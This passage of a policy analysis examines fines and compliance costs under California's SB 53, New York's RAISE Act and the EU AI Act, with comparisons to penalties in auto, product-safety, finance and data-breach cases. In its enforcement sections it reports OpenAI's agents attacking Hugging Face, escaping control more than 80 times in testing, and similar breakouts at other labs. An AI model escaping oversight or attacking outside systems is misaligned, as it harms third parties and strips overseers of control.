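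A frontier developer with $50 million in annual revenue and no affiliates would not face a fine under either clause for the same mistake. The RAISE Act as passed would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million, a fifth of the developer's annual revenue, if it had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Of all the versions of these laws, that one best fits Clark's warning.

A fine can also be compared with a company's computing costs and the money it has raised. The passed act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, so even the maximum first fine would have been less than 10% of that spending. For the 150-person laboratory, $10 million is 25% of annual revenue, 3.3% of the computing cost of its model and 0.5% of the $2 billion it raised from investors. The last comparison is probably the most useful for a company that relies on investors'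 money, as long as it hasn't already spent most of it.

The current laws can reach a small laboratory only through the affiliate rule. If the laboratory belongs to the investment group with $580 million in combined revenue, it is a large frontier developer and can be fined up to $1 million. The maximum fine is 2.5% of the laboratory's own revenue but less than 0.2% of the group's. Whether it would harm the laboratory depends on whether the owner is willing to help pay it.

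Eden gives a different example, a company with $50 million in funding for which a $1 million fine, or 2% of that funding, "could be an existential threat". The example combines the distillation rule from the act as passed with the $1 million maximum from the amendment that removed that rule, so the two were never law together. Even under the act as passed, a startup that had spent $5 million on distillation would have had no duties. Eden's more persuasive point is that an early fine could make it harder for a startup to raise money, since investors may care more about trouble with regulators than about the size of the fine.

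### One maximum for giants and small laboratories

Kevin Frazier (2025) argued in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, a little over a week before the legislature passed the act, that a laboratory will treat a violation as a cost of doing business if $10 million is a small fraction of its revenue. For a smaller laboratory, the same penalty "could amount to an existential event". The act might therefore strengthen the companies most likely to build very powerful models by removing some of their competitors.

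He is right that the maximum fine would have been a much heavier burden for a small company. The $10 million maximum was 25% of revenue for the laboratory with $40 million in sales and 0.03% for a company with $30 billion. The word "existential" is harder to justify, because a court that set the amount by severity would have had no reason to impose the maximum for a late report. The fine for a serious violation could have bankrupted a laboratory that had just spent its last round of funding on a training run. A month after a successful round, the same fine would have been costly but survivable.

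The amendment removed most of the danger to smaller laboratories. The act now allows fines only for companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue, so the $1 million maximum for a first violation is always below 0.2% of the group's revenue. The amendment also strengthened the other half of Frazier's argument, that large companies can ignore the fines, because it lowered that maximum from $10 million.

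Tying fines to computing costs, as SB 1047 did, would not have solved the problem for laboratories with little revenue, because a company's computing costs may far exceed its sales. Under the 5% rule in the RAISE Act as introduced, the 150-person laboratory would have faced a fine of up to $15 million, more than the fixed maximum.

Frazier also warned that an attorney general's office with few staff might go after the smallest laboratories first, since they have less experience with compliance and the large ones have excellent lawyers. This is a reasonable worry about any law that leaves enforcement to one busy office, though he cited no cases in which it had happened. But elected attorneys general may gain more from suing a famous company than an obscure one.

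New York has since made a staff shortage less likely. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review guide, and large developers will pay for the office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the amended act, even the easiest company for that unit to pursue would be part of a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

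### Daily fines in the RAISE Act 2.0

A new bill in New York would make the fines much larger and restore some of the danger to laboratories with low revenue. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October 2026. Gounardes said companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

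Fines under the bill would be up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to the news site PYMNTS. At the top rate, the fine for a first violation would exceed the 2025 text's $10 million maximum on the 11th day. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, 30 times the maximum for a repeat violation under the amended act.

A daily fine gives a company that has missed a deadline more reason to hurry than a fixed maximum does, because each day of delay increases the most it can owe. Daily fines are better suited to missing documents, which a company can publish to stop the fine, than to disputed ones. If the company and the state disagree for six months about whether a framework is detailed enough, the possible fine for a first violation grows to about $180 million, and the company may give in even if its reading of the law is correct.

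The bill would also extend the heavier duties to any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on developing its models over three years. StateScoop reports that this change is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. The 150-person laboratory would be covered if it spent more than half of its $2 billion on its models within three years, even if it earned nothing.

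At that minimum level of spending, the laboratory would spend an average of about $333 million a year on model development. A $90 million fine would be 27% of one year's budget, while for a company with $30 billion in revenue it would be 0.3% of revenue. Frazier's argument therefore applies more strongly to the RAISE Act 2.0 than to the current law. But a laboratory would be fined that much only if it left a first violation uncorrected for 90 days, or a repeat violation for 30, which is much more serious than a minor slip.

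Covered developers would have several new duties, and so more ways to incur the fine:

- quarterly reports on how much of their AI research is automated, including work on future models;
- reports within 72 hours of significant increases in model risk or in the ability to automate research;
- a yearly audit by independent examiners licensed by the state;
- a senior officer's certification of the company's filings.

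Beyond requiring disclosure, the bill would let the office in the Department of Financial Services limit the computing that a developer uses for training or automated research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. It would also let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York.

Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that the examiners were one of the bill's most important parts, because regulators now depend on what companies volunteer and what employees are brave enough to report. He said the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to information. The officer's certification may draw the same objection that Ramaswamy made to the sworn lists of risks in SB 1047.

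### The European Union's maximum for small firms

The claim that fines threaten small companies is stronger against the European Union's AI Act than against either state law. For most breaches by companies that supply or use AI systems, Article 99 of the act as adopted in 2024 sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including startups, Article 99(6) sets the maximum at the lower of the two figures.

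Makers of general-purpose models instead fall under Article 101, which sets the maximum fine at the higher of the same two figures. Small companies get no reduction, because the relief in Article 99(6) covers only fines under Article 99.

A European company that sells software for ranking job applicants, with 150 employees and €40 million in turnover, faces a maximum fine of €1.2 million for most breaches, or 3% of its turnover. A European company of the same size that trains general-purpose models faces a maximum of €15 million under Article 101, or 37.5% of its turnover. A model maker with €30 billion in turnover would face up to €900 million under the same article, which is again 3%. Article 101 can therefore cost a small model maker a larger share of its turnover than it can cost a large one. Neither California nor New York could fine the small model maker under its frontier law, because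 the company's turnover is far below $500 million.

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and whether the fine is proportionate. These safeguards should keep the fine for a late training summary far below €15 million. Extending the lower maximum of Article 99(6) to small model makers would give them the same protection the act already gives small companies that sell hiring software.

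## What fines regulators impose for missing, late or false safety reports

By the start of December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine against an AI developer under a safety disclosure law. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws were not due to take effect until January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models in August 2026 but is not known to have used it.

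SB 53 has led to one well-documented allegation, and California has sued OpenAI under older laws, but neither case shows how large the fine for a late report would be. The best evidence is the fines regulators have imposed on car makers, toy and appliance sellers, lenders and websites for similar failures.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had placed in the "high" cybersecurity category of its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. That would have violated SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks.

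In its defence, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

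This is close to what opponents mean by a technical violation, since OpenAI was accused of breaking a promise, not of causing harm. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release and publishing the change, as SB 53 allows. A smaller company could do the same at little cost if someone checked its framework before each release.

Nolan wrote that the penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how severe the violation was and how long it lasted. The clause reproduced by Public.Law mentions only severity, and a court would have to find several violations for the total to exceed $1 million. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it has not publicly sued over the release.

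### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

SB 53's wording left some doubt about whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His view does not bind a court, but the state would struggle to fine OpenAI for not filing a report when the office that receives such reports said it was not required. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that none of these incidents triggered the law.

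The state turned to other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. He sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

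Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance. Neither claim is for the penalty set by SB 53. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

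IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. But courts can count violations of the law California is suing under in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250, half the maximum, for each deceptive communication. If a court counted misleading statements to OpenAI's customers the same way, the total could far exceed SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

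The Unfair Competition Law has no revenue threshold, so a six-person startup that lied to customers about the safety of its product could face these penalties even without SB 53. But unlike SB 53's penalty clause, the law requires courts to consider the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth when they set the amount.

Four days before the state sued, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order, not a fine. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, but private plaintiffs have still taken frontier developers to court over the same events.

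### Reporting failures in other industries

Four older systems require companies to tell a regulator about dangers or security failures, mostly within a day to a few days. The table lists the amounts the authorities announced. Revenue figures are approximate.

| Duty and maximum fine | Company | What it did | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety reports: $35 million for a related series of violations in 2014, about $130 million by 2023 | Cruise, a robotaxi company with $100 million in revenue, controlled by General Motors | Left a crucial fact out of crash reports | $1.5 million (2024) |
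| Same | Honda, over $100 billion | Failed to report 1,729 deaths and injuries over 11 years | $70 million (2015) |
| Same | Ferrari, about 7,000 cars a year | Failed to file safety reports for three years | $3.5 million (2014) |
| US product hazard reports: roughly $15 million to $17 million for a related series, depending on the year | Peloton, $3.6 billion | Reported a dangerous treadmill late | $16.0 million, plus $3.0 million for selling recalled machines (2023) |
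| Same | phil&teds USA, a small seller of children's products | Failed to report a dangerous high chair | $3.5 million, all but $200,000 suspended (2015) |
| New York financial cybersecurity rules: maximums per violation or per day, with no overall limit | Residential Mortgage Services, a regional lender | Did not report a breach, and certified that it complied | $1.5 million (2021) |
| Same | Carnival, $12 billion | Reported a breach about ten months late, among other failures | $5 million (2022) |
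| EU data breach reports: €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Booking.com, part of a group with $15 billion | Reported a breach 22 days late | €475,000 (2020) |
| Same | Twitter, $3.5 billion | Reported a breach late and documented it poorly | €450,000 (2020) |

Of the companies in the table, Cruise is the most similar to the well-funded laboratory with little revenue. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The agency's fine was a little over 1% of the maximum and about 1.5% of Cruise's annual revenue.

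Cruise also paid $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, bringing its total penalties to about $2.1 million. The fines were a minor part of the damage to Cruise. California suspended its permits for driverless cars within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. SB 53 involves no permit that the state could suspend, so a frontier developer that filed a similarly incomplete report would not risk suspension under the act.

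Ferrari's case shows how a change in a company's affiliates can add to its reporting duties. NHTSA had treated Ferrari as a small-volume manufacturer, so it had to report deaths but did not have to file the full quarterly reports. It lost that status after its parent, Fiat, took control of Chrysler in 2011, although Ferrari had hardly grown. A small laboratory bought by a large technology company would similarly move into SB 53's upper tier, and its staff might not realize that it had.

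The Consumer Product Safety Commission must consider a company's size when setting fines, including how to avoid undue harm to small businesses. This helps explain why phil&teds had to pay only $200,000 of a $3.5 million fine. The California and New York AI laws rely on the $500 million threshold instead, so a company just above it has no claim to a reduced fine.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new AI office, also issues cybersecurity rules with the same 72-hour deadline as the RAISE Act. Its routine examinations can uncover breaches. In one at Residential Mortgage Services, examiners discovered that an intruder had, the year before, got into the email account of an employee who handled loan applicants' personal data. The department licenses these lenders and can impose fines directly in settlements with them. But under the RAISE Act it can impose only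 the daily fine for disclosure statements, and the attorney general must go to court for anything larger.

Most of these fines were larger than the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53, and fairly small companies paid some of them.

### Whether maximum fines are kept for severe cases

Bores predicted that courts would apply the maximum only to severe violations. European fines for late reports of data breaches support his prediction. Booking.com learned in January 2019 that criminals had tricked hotel staff into revealing their logins and had accessed the data of more than 4,000 customers. Based on the group's revenue, the maximum fine for reporting the breach late was about $300 million, and the Dutch regulator fined the company roughly 0.2% of that. Ireland's regulator first proposed to fine Twitter between €135,000 and €275,000, and raised the amount only after other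 European authorities objected that it was too low.

Peloton paid the maximum fine for its late report, but its case was severe. By the time it told the commission about the treadmill, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child.

Honda's case is harder to classify. The company paid the maximum twice, $35 million for missing reports of deaths and injuries and $35 million for missing warranty data. It blamed errors in data entry and computer coding, and too narrow a reading of the rules. Any one of those mistakes would count as technical, but they continued for 11 years, and NHTSA said Honda had known of a discrepancy since 2011 without fixing it. Bores's prediction holds if "severe" includes a small error that a company knowingly leaves in place. An AI developer would then face much more risk from ignoring the first warning about a defective template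 than from the defect itself.

The clearest evidence against Bores's position involves small sums. California requires data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with, to register every year, and fines them $200 for each day they are late. In November 2024, the state's privacy agency settled with two small brokers, Growbots for $35,400 and UpLead for $34,400, which equal 177 and 172 days at the full rate. The agency did not reduce the fines for lack of harm, presumably because a fixed daily fine leaves little to argue about. New York similarly charges unregistered large frontier developers $1,000 a day, so they should expect to pay in full.

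All of the fines in the table came from regulators' own decisions or settlements, whereas Bores was talking about courts. Settlements are also a selected sample, because regulators tend to publicise the cases they consider important. A company that files three days late and receives a warning letter usually does not appear in any record. A company that expects to win may refuse to settle, and the regulator may then drop the case. The table therefore probably overstates what a company pays for an ordinary late report, and it does not show how often regulators punish one.

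With those limits, the record suggests that a single late report that harmed nobody would bring a large AI developer no fine or one well below $1 million. A false report about an injury, or a failure the company knew about and did nothing about, could easily bring the maximum fine.

### Which companies regulators pursue first

Frazier predicted that a short-staffed attorney general might begin with the smallest laboratories. As examples of regulators lacking resources, he cited California's privacy agency, which had missed its deadlines for writing rules, and Kai Zenner, an adviser at the European Parliament, who doubted that governments in budget crises would choose to spend money on AI regulation over public services. These examples show that regulators may act late, but not which companies they choose to act against.

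The data brokers are better evidence for him. The same privacy agency fined Growbots and UpLead for failing to register several months before it fined Honda's American subsidiary $632,500 in March 2025 for privacy violations. A missing registration is easy to prove, and a small company has little reason to spend more on lawyers than it would pay in fines, so an office with few staff can close many such cases. Spain's data protection authority has imposed hundreds of GDPR fines, many of them for a few thousand euros on small businesses. Small companies do get fined under laws that cover everyone, though usually in small amounts.

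Enforcement against AI developers has so far focused on well-known companies. Bonta chose OpenAI for his first suit over an AI cyberattack, after opening an investigation in January into sexual images made with xAI's Grok. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Associated Press counted at least eight states already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. The non-profits also chose five of the industry's best-known companies.

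One reason is probably that few voters have heard of a 150-person laboratory. Another is that OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack before the state sued. A large company that publishes a lot also gives investigators more evidence, though Frazier assumed that large companies would be harder to catch.

Suing a large AI company takes effort. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides California Attorney General Rob Bonta. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A smaller company might have settled before the complaint was filed, and an office with two lawyers might have preferred to pursue a company of that size.

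Both states are adding staff. Bonta said in February that he was building AI expertise in his office, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report based on a Reuters interview. New York's AI unit will be able to enforce the RAISE Act from January. More staff should help an office bring difficult cases against large developers, though they would also let it pursue more easy cases.

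SB 53 cannot really test Frazier's prediction, because its penalties do not apply to the small laboratories he had in mind. The least experienced companies that current laws can fine will be those whose revenue has just passed $500 million. If regulators begin with late registrations, as California's privacy agency did, one of these companies could well be among the first fined.

Frazier also worried that state judges often have little training in AI, and that later courts may feel bound by an early decision that rests on a misunderstanding. Such a decision could affect smaller companies even if the first defendant is a large one. Suppose a court held that OpenAI had to follow the strictest possible reading of an ambiguous sentence in its framework. A laboratory that became a large frontier developer two years later would have to draft its own framework under that ruling, despite having had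 no say in the case.

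## What compliance costs and whether it weighs more on small firms

A company that complies with a safety disclosure law pays no fines, but it still has to pay people to write its reports, check its public statements and watch for incidents. If a developer spends $400,000 a year on this work and has a 2% chance each year of a $500,000 fine, the fine costs it an average of $10,000 a year, a fortieth of what it spends on compliance.

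The cost of complying and the risk of a fine are connected, because a higher maximum fine gives lawyers a reason to check more carefully. But neither state's penalty clause covers a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, so the cost of complying is nearly the whole burden for such a company.

### One bill at three sizes of company

The table applies the investors' and trade groups' fixed-cost argument to three companies that each spend $400,000 a year on compliance.

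| Annual revenue | Annual compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $50 million | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| $5 billion | $400,000 | 0.008% |

Real costs are rarely this fixed. A company with $5 billion in revenue probably releases more models and has more staff to inform of their rights, so it might spend five times as much. That would still be only 0.04% of its revenue, 1/200 of the smallest company's share. The argument holds as long as costs grow more slowly than revenue.

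But revenue can be a poor guide to what a young laboratory can afford. For the 150-person laboratory described earlier, $400,000 is 1% of revenue, but only 0.13% of the computing cost of its model and 0.02% of the money it raised from investors.

### Estimates for the frontier laws

Few people have tried to estimate what the frontier laws cost developers. Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, gave the text of the RAISE Act to several leading language models and had them estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which he described as effectively one full-time employee.

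At $150 an hour for the company's own staff, that comes to about $160,000 to $420,000. If outside lawyers did all the work at $600 an hour, it would come to about $640,000 to $1.7 million. The highest figure, $1.7 million, is 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 4.2% for the laboratory that earns $40 million.

A language model estimated the hours, and nobody has checked them against a real company's timesheets. Rinehart had tried a similar method on three other AI bills. The models' cost estimates were often close to the official ones but higher for later years, and he concluded that official projections "may be overly optimistic". Both sets of figures are forecasts, so comparing them cannot show which is closer to what companies end up spending. His RAISE Act figures are also based on an early version that required an independent audit, so they are probably too high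 for the amended act. A laboratory that has never written a safety policy might still need more time than he allows.

The official fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, so it is little help in judging what compliance costs companies. The California Legislature listed the costs of the consortium planning the public computing cluster, of running the cluster and of enforcing the whistleblower rules. It called the last two "unknown but potentially significant".

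Newsom's working group discussed companies' costs but gave no figures. Bommasani and colleagues argued that disclosure is fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They added that incident reporting costs a company money only when it has an incident, and that the state can lower the cost further by providing a simple online form and not asking for the same facts twice.

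Reporting incidents also requires monitoring, since a developer can report a model's deception only if it can detect it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves wrote that companies must be equipped to monitor for the events they have to report. Monitoring costs money all year, even if no incident occurs. A large developer will be doing it anyway to protect its business, but a new laboratory may have to build a system from nothing.

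In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that a company's capacity to deal with regulators tends to rise with its computing budget, so compliance would be a small fraction of what it spends on development. This argument applies to any law with a computing threshold, and the figures above fit it, since even $1.7 million is less than 0.6% of the $300 million that the 150-person laboratory spent on computing. The argument depends on frontier training staying expensive, and Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would make less sense if better algorithms made it cheaper.

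This evidence suggests that a frontier developer's yearly compliance cost is more likely to be in the hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars than in the tens of millions, though none of it is an actual measurement.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

Much larger figures circulate for the European Union's AI Act, the best known being that it adds 17% to the cost of AI. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, wrote that the act would add up to 17% to the development costs of affected projects. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, repeated the figure as a share of an AI system's total expense.

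The number comes from a study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, made it famous. In the center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller added that the act would cut AI investment by almost 20% and warned that a typical small or mid-sized company with a "high-risk" AI system would pay up to €400,000.

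The researchers who had produced the 17% figure objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that it was an upper limit for a company that did none of what the act required. Most companies already do some of it, such as checking that their systems are accurate. The figure also applied only to high-risk systems, such as software that grades students or decides who gets into a school, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems. The researchers suspected that the Center had multiplied 17% by all expected AI investment between 2021 and 2025.

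If the high-risk systems covered by the rules receive 10% of AI investment, correcting for that share alone lowers the average cost to 1.7% of all AI investment and the total from €31 billion to €3.1 billion. Allowing for what companies already do lowers it further. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

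The €400,000 figure has a similar history. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, the procedures a manufacturer uses to keep its products up to standard, would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thought the Center had probably added the highest set-up cost to the yearly maintenance cost. A company that already has such a system avoids most of these costs, and a company that builds one can use it for later products.

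Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, defended including the cost of quality management. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that this was "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had quality management. Each side has a point, depending on the company. A maker of medical scanners will have had such a system for years, but a two-year-old startup selling software to rank job applicants probably won't have one.

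European trade groups have since cited higher numbers. COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* puts initial costs at €600,000, including certification and staff, and says this would take 30–40% of a small or mid-sized company's profit, which implies a profit of €1.5 million to €2 million. That may fairly describe a small medical technology firm, but we can infer little from it about a company training frontier models.

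The 17% figure doesn't suit the frontier laws either. European legislators added duties for makers of general-purpose models after the 2021 proposal, so the study could not have included the cost of those duties. The systems it covered also cost about a thousandth as much as a frontier model. For the 150-person laboratory's $300 million model, 17% would be $51 million. At $150 an hour, that would pay for 340,000 hours of work, or about 163 full-time employees for a year, which is more than the laboratory's entire staff. Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act was 2,810 hours.

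### Compliance work by size of firm

Direct estimates are limited, so the better evidence on who bears the burden comes from other fields. The widest study, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), covers the whole American economy and measures how much of a firm's wage bill pays for work that government rules require.

They used keywords, manual sorting and language-processing software to rate how closely each of the 19,636 job tasks in a federal database related to regulation. From these ratings they calculated how much of each occupation's work was compliance. They applied the results to a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014, which recorded the occupations and wages at each one.

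By the strictest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The smallest firms therefore had the lightest burden relative to wages, whereas fixed costs alone would give them the heaviest.

Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes of this pattern. Many American rules exempt small firms or impose fewer requirements on them, so a growing firm takes on more duties as it passes each limit. Above about 500 employees, firms can hand compliance work to specialists, and the work's share of the wage bill falls. The researchers found no sign that inspectors were lenient enough with small firms to explain the pattern. Fortune (2024) described the result as easier entry for small firms but "a big hill to climb" as they expand.

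The study probably understates the burden on very small companies, because it counts employees and equipment but not outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cited industry surveys in which outside advisers made up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Those averages are a poor guide for a startup of seven engineers, which would have to hire outside lawyers for nearly all its legal work. The study also leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules, which matters most to new companies.

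Its central finding carries over quite well to the California and New York laws, because they also require less of smaller companies. But the paper's limit of 500 employees is very different from the laws' limit of $500 million in revenue. An AI company can earn $500 million with a few dozen employees, so a firm that counts as tiny in Trebbi and colleagues' data could have all the duties of a large frontier developer.

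### Two duties under Sarbanes-Oxley

American accounting law allows a closer comparison because one of its requirements applies to every public company, while another exempts many smaller ones. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether their company's internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate, are working. Section 404(b), the requirement with the exemption, makes an outside auditor examine and report on that assessment.

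All public companies must do the managers' assessment, but those with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million do not need the auditor's report. Since 2020, companies with less than $100 million in revenue have also been exempt from the report if their float is below $700 million. Some newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the cost of complying with section 404 in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Two of the studies it examined found that smaller companies spent more on compliance as a share of their assets. GAO also cited a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of more than 500 respondents. Companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, and those above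 $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Compliance costs therefore rose much more slowly than revenue, as the fixed-cost argument assumes.

GAO looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's report between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to test their controls in advance. They rose by $47,000 the year after. The sample was too small to represent all public companies, and auditors don't bill separately for the report, so it may not account for the whole increase.

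For some companies the change is much bigger. A representative of an exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. This forecast deserves some caution because the company had an interest in keeping its exemption.

Older figures look worse for small companies, but most of the gap between small and large companies cannot be due to section 404, which regulators had postponed for most of the smallest companies at the time. Fox News reported an earlier GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces the figures for the sizes in between, which fall from 56 cents to 40, 30 and 25 as companies get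 larger. The gap shows that any audit is relatively expensive for a small company.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) cites a widely used American Electronics Association estimate that section 404 cost about 0.5% of revenue for a multibillion-dollar company and close to 3% for small ones. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, 0.5% is $25 million. Protiviti's later survey suggests around $1 million in internal costs for a company of that size, and perhaps twice that with auditors' fees. Some of the difference probably reflects a real fall in costs, since the first year was unusually expensive and regulators simplified the audit in 2007. But the industry group's early estimate poorly predicted what companies paid later, and current estimates for AI laws are also early.

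The comparison suggests that outside audits deserve the most attention in the frontier laws. GAO calculated from a 2013 study that auditors' fees were almost half of what covered companies spent on section 404. Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit, and the RAISE Act 2.0 would too, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not. Few firms know how to audit a frontier developer, so the first audits may well be expensive.

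Disclosure can also benefit the company that makes it. GAO reviewed several studies in which newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties sold their shares at a lower price, probably because investors knew less about them. Divakaruni and Jones (2021) found that newly listed companies invested more while they were exempt but used their money better after they lost their exemptions. A clear transparency report might similarly help a small laboratory win cautious customers, though nobody has tested this.

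### Staying small to stay exempt

An exemption with a sharp limit gives companies a reason to stay below it. Gao and colleagues tested whether companies did this to avoid section 404. They compared companies below the $75 million limit with slightly larger ones that had to comply, before the act and after regulators first postponed compliance for the smaller group in 2003. If the smaller companies changed their behaviour only after 2003, and the larger ones did not change in the same way, the limit was the likely reason.

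The smaller companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter, which would lower their share price when regulators measured their float on the quarter's last trading day. The effects were weaker among companies further from the limit. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were trying to save shareholders money or avoid scrutiny themselves.

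*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates the cost of the rules from the same behaviour. If unusually many companies have a float just below a limit and few have one just above it, the rules that apply above it must be costly enough to be worth avoiding. A 2021 CLS Blue Sky Blog post with the same title explains that companies clustered below three such limits while the rules were in force, but not in years without them.

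According to Columbia Business School, the size of the cluster implied costs of 1.2% to 1.8% of a company's market value near certain limits, or $1.2 million to $1.8 million for a company worth $100 million. Ewens and colleagues put the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of market value for the median public company. They also found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies, so a real burden need not be the main reason companies leave a market.

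Frontier developers have less reason to stay below $500 million in revenue. Suppose the extra duties of a large frontier developer cost $1 million a year, and the company keeps half of each additional dollar of sales as profit. Turning away customers would then be profitable only if its revenue would otherwise be below $502 million. A company of that size growing by 50% a year adds $2 million in annual revenue about every three days, so it would soon pass that level.

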